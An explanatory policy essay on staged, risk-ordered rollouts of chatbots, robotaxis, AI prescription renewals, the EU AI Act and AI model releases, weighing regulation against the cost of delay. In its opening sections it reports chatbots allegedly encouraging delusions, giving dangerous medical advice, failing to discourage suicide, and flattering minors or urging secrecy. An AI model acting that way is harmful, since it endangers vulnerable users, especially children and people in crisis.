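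In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, such as describing its app as suitable for ages 12 or 13 and up. The states also cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failure to discourage suicide, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

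The dates of the main protections show how long people used the products without them. The last column counts months from the product's release.

| People exposed | Product released | Protection | In effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in Italy | November 2022 | Users state their age, after a regulator's temporary ban | April 2023 | 5 |
| Teenagers on ChatGPT | November 2022 | Parental controls | September 2025 | 34 |
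| Minors on Character.AI | September 2022 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | 38 |
| Minors on ChatGPT who gave no age or a false one | November 2022 | Software that estimates a user's age | January 2026 | 38 |
| Minors in New York | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | Ban on 12 kinds of chatbot feature | January 2027 | 49 |
| People connecting medical records to ChatGPT | January 2026 | Additional encryption; adults only | January 2026 | 0 |

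The products had some safeguards earlier. For example, OpenAI trained its models to direct people in crisis to helplines, and Character.AI gave teenagers a more restrictive model in December 2024. But most protections designed for minors arrived about three years after minors could first use the products. Only the medical-records feature launched with its main protections, and OpenAI had decided in advance who could use it.

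Lawsuits and publicity seem to have sped up some of these changes. A week after the 16-year-old's parents sued, OpenAI announced a plan for the next 120 days, including stronger protections for teenagers and a way to add trusted contacts. It was also beginning to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI must have been working on at least some of this before the suit, so the timing doesn't prove that the suit caused the changes. Character.AI didn't close open-ended chat to minors until 13 months after the mother in Florida sued.

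New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, covers far more than companion apps. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes a definition broad enough to include nearly any chatbot that responds to a user over time. The law exempts only chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as customer service, and most of those must also be unable to discuss anything else. The banned features include claiming to be a real person with emotions, flattering a child and encouraging secrecy, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that several of the categories are broad or undefined, which could make the law hard to enforce.

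The law also applies to any user whose age the company hasn't checked. A company must therefore confirm that a user is an adult before offering the forbidden features, which creates an order by age that the original releases lacked. LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't need a government identity document, and then delete the data. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each affected child as one violation, a company could owe $250 million for 10,000 children. That would bring the company's private damages closer to the harm it causes, without anyone having to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular injury.

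New York tells companies which features to remove. California's September 2026 law instead requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did to eliminate them and submit to an independent audit. This may work better for harms that legislators haven't thought of, because companies have to look for the dangers themselves.

### Deaths without a baseline

We can't tell from thirty-three lawsuits whether ChatGPT makes suicide more common. More than 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have talked to it beforehand.

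The count of lawsuits would also look much the same if the chatbot were saving lives overall, because families can sue over a death that a chatbot may have encouraged but not over one it prevented. A 1 percent rise or fall in the suicide rate among its users would mean about 720 more or fewer deaths each year. The lawsuits are still valuable evidence of how harm can occur, because they may contain full conversations that researchers don't otherwise see. If the transcripts are as the families describe them, they show faults that OpenAI should fix whatever the chatbot's overall effect on suicide.

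Staging could help measure that overall effect. A company introducing a new safeguard could give it to a random half of users some months before the rest and compare the two groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent fall in suicides, the company would need to follow about 31 million people for a year. ChatGPT has more than enough users. But the company would also need death records, and delaying a safeguard that probably works would be hard to defend. Researchers could detect changes in more common outcomes, such as emergency visits, with far fewer people.

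Without such a study, it is hard to decide how much access people in crisis should have. Teenagers and people in distress may get comfort or sound advice from a chatbot when nobody is awake to help. Anthropic found that 22 percent of people asking Claude for guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals. It could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or who they would have asked instead. A ban on minors would prevent some harm but also remove some help, and nobody has measured how much of each.

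### Slow hospitals and fast patients

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee every condition in which a complex model will have to work. They expect slow adoption to continue, partly because regulators enforce it.

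A good example is a tool from Epic, a medical software company, meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that the doctor had noticed the illness. A hospital that has had this experience has good reason to test the next tool slowly.

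Robotaxis also support the argument, because Waymo took nearly six years to expand from one city to 14, though most of that growth came in 2026.

The evidence from medicine is more mixed. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of US doctors who used some kind of AI at work rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024, but much of that use was for paperwork. In November 2026 OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* offered health organisations agents that operate software across their systems. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, named the US health companies CVS Health and Cigna in connection with the launch. This shows that large institutions are interested in more than chat, but the announcement doesn't show how many hospitals use the agents or whether they involve them in treatment decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing availability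 with use.

Patients have adopted AI without waiting for hospitals to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor define adoption as a decision by an individual, team or firm to use a technology, and by that definition 300 million people a week have adopted AI for questions about health. This took less than four years, and no regulator decided whether it could move from one stage to the next. Most of these questions are probably trivial, or replace a web search that was no more reliable. But Anthropic also found requests about medication doses and infant care, which are not trivial. Even if only one in 100 of these users asked a question where a wrong answer would be dangerous, that would be 3 million people a week.

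Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that adoption looks slower when researchers measure how much people use AI. By August 2024, 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that such comparisons depend on somewhat twisted choices of measure. The objection seems right for safety, because the time someone spends on a question has nothing to do with how much harm a wrong answer could do. For example, asking whether to stop taking a drug may take only two minutes.

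Their argument therefore works much better for institutions than for individuals. A hospital has lawyers, procurement rules and staff who must change how they work, and it can expect to pay if a patient dies. Someone with a phone has none of these reasons to wait. Regulators are also less likely to step in. In January 2026 the head of the FDA said the agency would limit its regulation of software that supports healthy lifestyles, according to a Reuters report cited in HMP Global's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health*. Narayanan and Kapoor favour new rules when people find consequential new uses for AI, but huge numbers of people were already using it for health before most governments had considered any rules.

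Slow adoption by institutions may even increase risky use by individuals. Some people in Anthropic's study told Claude they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. A clinic that spends two years testing a chatbot protects its patients from that chatbot's mistakes, but in the meantime some of them will ask a general chatbot at home, where no clinician checks the answers. They might still be better off than with no advice.

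## Rollout orders that regulators and developers have imposed

People began asking chatbots about their health before any regulator or hospital had decided who should use them first. In other cases, a regulator or developer has set the order. Most of the orders below put safer settings early, but few made each stage depend on evidence from the previous one.

| Rollout | Who set the order | What ranked the stages | What opened the next stage | Who checked |
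|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in California | State regulators | How much a human supervises the car | Test miles and a safety case | Two state agencies |
| AI prescription renewals in Utah | The state and the company | How much a physician reviews; riskier drugs left out | Patient numbers and "consistent safety" | The company's physicians, then the state |
| High-risk AI in the European Union | EU lawmakers | Legal category of use | A date | No check under these duties until that date |
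| Waymo's robotaxis | Waymo | How much a human supervises the car | An internal readiness review | Waymo's Safety Board |
| Tesla's driver-assistance beta | Tesla | Drivers' safety scores | A lower minimum score | Tesla |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Size of the model | Research and monitoring for misuse | OpenAI, with outside researchers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Type of user | New safeguards | Anthropic |

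### California's permits

A company that wants to run driverless cars in California must test them with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the current rules in April. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles, software and operations are safe.

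The mileage requirement is a weak test. By Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco, human drivers would average about 0.34 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so a driverless fleet twice as dangerous would still have about an even chance of finishing the phase without an injury crash. By late 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving 50,000 miles roughly every four hours.

The safety case therefore matters much more. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a safety case must address at least 14 areas and that the DMV will evaluate its substance, with outside technical help if necessary. Federal regulators have only encouraged companies to publish safety assessments, and don't approve them. The DMV must be satisfied that a system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury before it grants a deployment permit, but the rules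 don't define that phrase, so two officials could disagree about whether the same safety case passes.

Companies must also go back to the DMV to change any of seven things, from the level of automation to the days of operation. A change brings further requirements for mileage and evidence. With one-off approval, a company could get a permit for an easy setting and then use it in a harder one.

California stages the rollout of autonomous vehicles mostly by degree of human supervision rather than by location. One exception bars some driverless vehicles from most local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says it wants to avoid unnecessary detours through residential neighbourhoods, school zones and urban cores. The people at risk on those roads are often pedestrians, although a ranking by speed alone would put the roads among the safest.

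California approves new areas separately, but the areas are very large. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, allowed Waymo to expand to the rest of the Bay Area, to Sacramento, and to Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. According to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), the DMV had approved the same areas in 2025. Waymo said it would expand gradually, starting with San Diego while it continued testing in Sacramento. The regulators had approved dense cities and quiet suburbs together, so Waymo chose the order in which to enter them.

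The DMV can also reverse a stage of a rollout. The April rules let it restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without withdrawing the permit. In November it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. In 2023 it had suspended Cruise's driverless permits entirely. A regulator that can impose partial restrictions can probably act sooner, because it doesn't have to close a city service over a fault on freeways.

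Cruise had passed every stage of California's earlier permit system before the suspension, which suggests that a permit is limited evidence of safety. The new rules require more evidence, but they have been in force for less than a year.

Florida and Texas have no comparable sequence. Since 2019 Florida has let companies that meet insurance and equipment requirements run driverless cars without first proving to the state that the cars are safe. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation, but companies largely certify their own compliance. The state can suspend them if a problem appears. Federal recalls apply in all three states.

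Waymo's injury crash rate is lower in Austin, where the rules are lighter, than in San Francisco or Los Angeles, though the Austin rate is based on very few crashes. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of California's rules, because Waymo runs similar software everywhere. A permit system would make the most difference for a company less careful than Waymo, and such a company might never apply for a permit in California.

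### AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's experiment is closer to a drug trial. Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. State law doesn't normally allow this, so Utah waived the relevant requirements. The FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

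The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The state prohibits it from handling controlled substances, and Fortune (2026) reported that the list also leaves out injectable drugs and drugs for pain and ADHD. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, has said the company hopes to add injectables, including the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes, once the system has proved safe, so the planned order runs from lower to higher risk, at least by the company's own ranking.

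Physician review decreases in three phases. Healthesystems, which manages pharmacy benefits, summarised the contract's terms:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone else until the contract ends | 5 to 10 percent of decisions, monthly |

Published accounts of these terms conflict, and the contract summary is more reliable where they do. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the first threshold as 250 patients, whereas Fortune reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, which could mean many more reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says physicians will check only 10 percent of cases in phase two, but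 the state has described that phase as requiring clinician review soon after each prescription.

Moving to the next phase depends on more than patient numbers. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins, but they didn't specify what error rate would qualify. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, requires monthly reports on how often physicians agree with the AI and on any complaints or health problems the company learns about. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

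The agreement protects Doctronic and its named prescribers from some professional enforcement, but patients can still sue. Doctronic also carries malpractice insurance for the AI. The damages it owes to patients should therefore be closer to the harm it causes than if the state had also waived liability.

Results from the first five months were good but not as good as Doctronic's earlier figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. For the other 9 percent, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate for 97 percent of the recommendations. Doctronic had told the state that its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2 percent of cases, but that figure came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals.

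Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. At the rates above, the first physician would question about 65, and neither physician would be satisfied with about 22. A physician can stop these renewals before they reach a pharmacy in phase one, but in phase two the patient may already have the drug. Most of these disagreements may not matter medically. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor-to-moderate at most.

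But 250 patients are too few to reveal a rare, serious error. If one patient in 1,000 would get a dangerous renewal, there is a 78 percent chance that none of the first 250 would. The chance of seeing no such case would still be 29 percent after phase two. Doctronic's own physicians also produced the published results, although the state has started an independent review.

Physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31 percent of the cases it declined to renew. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who need their medicine, but the phase one results would then come from a stricter system than the one entering phase two. A drug company that changed its formula between phases would normally have to show that the earlier results still applied.

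Doctronic's proposal for the pilot described routine refills as lower-risk encounters that deserved lighter regulation. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) disagreed in April, saying that every refill requires a clinical decision because a patient may have developed side effects or may no longer need the drug. The board had learned about the pilot only after it went live, and recommended suspending it immediately. State officials refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. They later set up a joint working group with the board.

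The board's description of a careful refill is convincing, but refills may not usually happen that way. Doctronic's proposal says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects and checks for drug interactions could be safer than the usual process. The pilot doesn't yet show this, because physicians' agreement with the AI isn't a measure of patients' health, and the state plans to measure most benefits in later phases.

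After seven months the pilot was still in phase one. The state may have been waiting for better evidence, but Fierce Healthcare doesn't report how many patients had taken part, so Doctronic may not have reached 250. The agreement lasts only 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. This deadline limits how long the experiment can run on waived rules, but it also gives the company a reason to hurry through the phase in which physicians catch mistakes before patients get the drug.

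### The EU AI Act's dates

The EU AI Act sets the order in which legal duties take effect but leaves companies to decide when to release their products. Its bans took effect first, in February 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, were due to begin in August 2026. These duties include managing risks, keeping records and making sure a human can oversee the system.

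The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems days before they were due to apply. They now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Until then, companies can sell high-risk systems without meeting these duties. This is almost the opposite of Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox, in which the regulator bars high-damage uses until a set date.

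Many systems will be exempt from the duties afterwards too. Under the Act's transition rule, a system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The new regulation clarifies that this rule covers a whole type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one copy before the date can keep selling others with the same design without complying.

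A company that first sells a hiring tool in Europe in November 2027 could still be selling it to new employers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk duties. A competitor that launched an identical tool in January 2028 would have to comply from the start. Both would still have to obey the Act's bans and other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination. The transition rule gives less protection to systems intended for public authorities, because their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

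The rule may also discourage improvements. A company that redesigned its tool to reduce bias might lose the exemption if the change counted as significant, while a company that left the bias alone would keep the exemption. The effect will depend largely on how regulators treat software that developers update every few weeks.

The Commission argued for a delay on the grounds that companies couldn't reasonably comply yet. The technical standards were late, and some countries were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission had also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and published a draft in May, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told the European Parliament that more time would provide legal certainty.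 More than 110 businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, that the delay would give companies a reason to release riskier systems early, because those carry the most obligations. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system released before December 2027 might stay exempt from it indefinitely.

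The critics are right about the incentive, though nobody has shown how many companies have acted on it. Some may not, because an employer might refuse to buy a tool that doesn't meet the new standards, and a company can't freeze a design for long in a fast-moving market. The Commission also had real reasons, since it is hard to comply with unfinished standards. But those reasons were all about whether regulators and companies were ready for the paperwork, and none was evidence that hiring or credit software had become safer.

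The law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the Commission originally proposed starting the duties 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that enough support for compliance was available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start dates. EU data protection authorities accepted that some delay might be justified but warned that a movable start would create legal uncertainty. Parliament and the member states then chose fixed dates, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the duties can no longer begin sooner if the standards are ready early.

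### Waymo's readiness reviews

Waymo decides for itself when its cars are ready for a new setting. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a sequence much like California's. People first drive the cars manually in a new place, then the software drives with a trained operator on board, and finally it drives without the operator. By September 2020 the company had driven more than 20 million miles with its software in control, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver.

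Before each rollout step, Waymo reviews one combination of operating domain, use and vehicle. It uses evidence from simulations, closed courses and public roads to check whether the software avoids crashes, completes trips without help and follows traffic rules. A Safety Board of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams approves new activities. The final decision rests on the test results and what Webb and Smith call "safety and engineering judgment".

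*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, which Waymo's researchers published in 2025, gives newer criteria for approving each software release. These approvals matter because an update can change the risk in every city at once. The school bus fault of 2025 came from such an update, several months after the criteria appeared. Waymo either missed the fault in its review or judged the remaining risk acceptable. In the summer of 2026 Waymo returned to freeways with software that had presumably passed a review, but its cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

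The reviews may still be useful despite these failures. Waymo's injury record is far better than human drivers', and outsiders don't see the releases that the company holds back. But in a review of this kind, Waymo checks whether a chosen setting is safe enough, not whether it should open a safer one first. The company can choose its next city for revenue and then check that its cars can cope there.

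### Tesla's safety scores

Tesla used driving scores to decide the order in which it expanded access to its Full Self-Driving Beta. The software could steer a car through city streets, but the driver had to watch the road and take over when necessary. In September 2021 Tesla let owners request the beta and began scoring their driving on measures such as hard braking and following too closely. The next month it gave the beta to about 1,000 owners with perfect scores of 100. It then lowered the minimum score in steps, to 80 by September 2022, and removed it that November for North American owners who had bought the feature.

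Starting with a small group limited the damage from an early fault. In October 2021 a new version of Tesla's software caused false collision warnings and sometimes unexpected braking. Tesla withdrew it within about a day, and the recall covered 11,704 cars. In February 2023, three months after Tesla dropped the minimum score, a recall for unsafe behaviour at junctions, such as going straight on from a turn-only lane, covered about 363,000 cars.

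The score was a reasonable way to choose the first users, but it measured how people drove, not how well they supervised software. Someone who brakes gently may still look at a phone while the car steers itself. Tesla also ranked only its customers, although pedestrians could encounter a car running the beta on any street where a customer chose to use it.

Tesla never published a safety level that the beta had to reach before the company lowered the minimum score. The several months between steps may have given its engineers time to find faults, but outsiders could not tell whether Tesla took a step because of the evidence or because of the number of paying customers waiting.

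### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it was worried that people would use the model to write convincing false text. Between releases, the company watched for misuse and shared larger versions with outside researchers. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, last, in November 2019. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although a Cornell survey had found that people rated the full model's text as slightly more credible than the next largest version's (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72).

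OpenAI gathered evidence between stages. But two computer science graduates had already built and published a model of the same size in August, so by November, continuing to withhold the original would have done little to protect people. A developer can control the order of release only while nobody else can offer the same thing.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Anthropic said in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model.

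This order ranked users by what they were likely to do with the model, which makes sense when the main danger is deliberate misuse. The two months gave the selected organisations a head start. Anthropic added safeguards for the next stage, so the first users' experience was only partial evidence about the version everyone else received. Anthropic also chose the users and the timing without needing approval from a regulator like the DMV.

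### Evidence, quotas and dates

Of the seven rollouts, only California's and Utah's require a company to show evidence to a public body before going further. Waymo, OpenAI and Anthropic considered evidence, but each company was the judge of that evidence and stood to gain from going ahead. Tesla published no test for its software. The EU phases in its high-risk duties solely by date.

Even in California and Utah, part of the requirement works like a date, because a company reaches 50,000 miles or 250 patients just by continuing to operate, however good its product is. These quotas are useful because they guarantee a minimum amount of experience, but they can't show that the experience was good enough. That is why the safety case and Utah's review of disagreements matter so much.

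The 3+3 rules in cancer trials are stricter, because they state in advance how many severe side effects will stop the trial. California's "unreasonable risk" and Utah's "consistent safety" standards leave the decision to officials. That flexibility has some value, because a numerical rule written in 2025 would probably not have limited how many times a robotaxi may drive between traffic cones. But officials who haven't set a limit in advance may find it hard to stop a popular product, especially when its failures have not yet hurt anyone.

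Regulators have acted on evidence most visibly when closing a stage that was already open. California stopped Cruise after an injury and barred Waymo from freeways after a series of incidents. It is harder to find a public case of a regulator refusing to open the next stage because the results of the previous one were inadequate. Some refusals may never become public, because a company that expects one can delay its application.

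### Moving to places with lighter rules

California has lost some of the driverless truck industry because of its strict rules. Until April 2026 the state barred driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so a company could not get a permit for one no matter how much evidence it had. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the state had lost considerable ground to Texas and Arizona, although several of the companies are based in California. One of them, Kodiak AI, first used driverless trucks commercially in the oilfields of West Texas. Those trucks ran mostly on private roads with little other traffic, so Kodiak still began in a fairly safe setting even though it launched outside a strict state.

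The same effect is weaker for robotaxis. The CPUC approved Waymo's new areas more than seven months after the DMV did. In the meantime, Waymo opened in six other cities, five in Texas and Florida and one in Tennessee. It might have done so anyway, since it had been preparing for some of them since 2025. It also stayed in San Francisco and Los Angeles, because both markets were valuable enough to justify the permits. Strict rules are more likely to drive companies away from a small market than from a large one.

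Doctronic chose Utah partly because of its rules. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the state had the "most mature AI sandbox". The company has also talked to regulators in Arizona, and Pavelle named Texas and Wyoming as states with similar programmes. Utah was more accommodating, but it also imposed phases and monthly reports, so patients there may get better protection than they would from an unsupervised chatbot. However, a state competing for such companies could offer them shorter phases or ask for less evidence.

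The EU's transition rule lets companies avoid strict duties without relocating if they release the product before the deadline. A company with a high-risk system nearly ready in the autumn of 2027 will therefore have a strong reason not to spend another three months testing it.

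## Whether a risk-ordered rollout should be required

A government could require companies to release a product in the safest settings first and to enter riskier ones only later. The argument for such a rule has four premises:

1. People can rank the settings by risk well enough before release.
2. Experience in safer settings teaches something about riskier ones.
3. The harm that the order prevents outweighs the benefit that it delays.
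4. A rule achieves this better than liability, insurance or taxes would.

Each premise may hold for one product and fail for another.

### Ranking risks before release

Incident counts are of little use for ranking products by risk without a measure of how much each product is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that monthly reports of autonomous vehicle incidents hardly changed between 2014 and 2025, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the mileage data covered only four years in California. Outsiders have even less usage data for most AI products, because companies rarely publish how often people use a product for each purpose.

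AI also lacks an agreed scale of danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, contrasts AI with nuclear facilities, which the government sorts into hazard categories with set safeguards for each. The proposal would have federal agencies publish similar levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Such a scale would rank models, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether tutoring or companionship products should be released first.

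One reply is that a rough ranking may be good enough. Suppose that delaying a dangerous use for a year prevents net harm worth 10, and that delaying a harmless one loses benefits worth 2. The delays are worthwhile if more than one in six of the delayed uses are dangerous. If the harm prevented were also worth 2, more than half would have to be dangerous. A regulator can therefore delay many harmless uses by mistake and still do more good than harm when the dangerous uses could be disastrous, but far fewer when harms and benefits are similar in size.

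### Learning about riskier settings from safer ones

In Jang's insurance model, a crash record in some cities may reveal little about crash rates in others. The model's 95 percent range is 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The middle estimates are probably too low, but the wide ranges still show how uncertain the predictions are. If Waymo drove its first million miles in Miami without a crash, the middle estimate there would fall from 0.7 to 0.3, while three crashes would raise it to 2.1. In the simpler method Jang also used, a million local miles would hardly change the estimate, so the value of a local trial depends heavily on the model.

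The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also warns that some AI systems may keep learning after release and that capable agents will create situations nobody has tested. Either could make earlier safety results less relevant.

Safe settings still reveal faults common to all settings. Waymo's school bus fault came from an update to the whole fleet, so any city with school buses could have exposed it. A safe setting also shows how quickly a company notices, reports and fixes a fault. But it reveals little about hazards it doesn't contain, so a company needs a small trial in the riskier setting to learn about those.

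### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known estimate of what caution costs comes from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that projects road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user chooses when the cars go on sale, how safe they are at first, how fast they improve and spread, and how much people drive. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, including these two:

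| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10 percent safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90 percent safer by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Driverless cars reach 80 percent of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them.

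Most of the lives are saved in later years, when the cars are safer and drive more miles. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. At that death toll, cars that were 10 percent safer and drove 1 percent of all miles would save about 37 lives a year, while cars that were 90 percent safer and drove 80 percent of miles would save about 27,000. Early release saves more lives in the model mainly because the cars begin to spread and improve sooner.

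The model can't predict how fast that will happen. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the model only works out the consequences of the user's assumptions. The model also has a single release date for the whole country, so it tests a high safety standard applied everywhere and can't compare different orders of release across settings. A risk-ordered rule would let the safer settings start at once. If it held back, for the full 20 years, settings that account for a fifth of the lives that could be saved, the additional deaths would be very roughly a fifth of the gap between the scenarios, or about 100,000. That is still an enormous number of deaths, so the length of the wait matters as much as the order.

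Kalra thought the right standard for releasing driverless cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. If cars were released when only slightly better, a backlash after one crash could halt the industry. Events have supported this concern. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) notes that public confidence fell and whole programmes shut down after two crashes, one in 2018 in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian and one involving Cruise in 2023. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a driverless-vehicle company, Nuro, but said that neither he nor the company had influenced the work.

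By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million rider-only miles, less than 0.01 percent of what Americans drive in a year, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the company's human benchmark. That reduction is not far from the level the early scenario reaches in 2035. The RAND researchers had thought it implausible that cars would improve quickly without widespread use. A gradual rollout may therefore sacrifice less learning than they feared.

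But delay now means more avoidable crashes per mile. Waymo's cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles, while a car 10 percent safer than the same benchmark would avoid about 0.4. These figures cover one company, and they don't yet show how many deaths its cars prevent, which is the outcome in RAND's model. Analysts also cautioned that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

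### When a dangerous setting should come first

If a product is safer than the alternative, delaying it does the most harm in dangerous places. Waymo's cars have about 6.0 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers in San Francisco, and 1.4 fewer in Phoenix. A rule that made companies start in the cities where human drivers crash least would shift Waymo's driving from San Francisco to Phoenix. Each ten million miles shifted would mean about 46 more injury crashes.

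Before launch, a company doesn't know how safe its product will be. Suppose it thinks its car will have either 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers or twice as many, and that whichever is true will hold in every city. Launching reduces expected crashes if the chance of the better outcome is above 56 percent. In that case the expected reduction is largest in the city with the worst human drivers, but if the chance is lower, launching anywhere would be expected to add crashes, and would add the fewest in the city with the safest drivers.

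Starting in a safer city to find out whether a car is good or bad may protect fewer people than it seems to. Human drivers would average three injury crashes over about 1.5 million miles in Phoenix or 450,000 in San Francisco. Over either distance, the bad car would average six and the good one 0.6. If the company stopped at the third crash, it would catch the bad car 94 percent of the time and wrongly stop the good one about 2 percent of the time. These odds are the same in both cities, and the company needs the same number of crashes to tell the cars apart, although in Phoenix those crashes would be spread over more miles.

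Starting in Phoenix helps if the company is slow to react, because fewer people get hurt each week while it decides. It also helps if the company can learn the same things from minor collisions or near misses as from injuries. Neither advantage exists when the company already has good evidence that its product is safer.

A sensible rule would therefore rank settings by added risk. The ranking would rely much more on judgement for a chatbot that answers medical questions than for robotaxis or drugs, because the chatbot has no clear baseline.

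### Liability, insurance and taxes as alternatives

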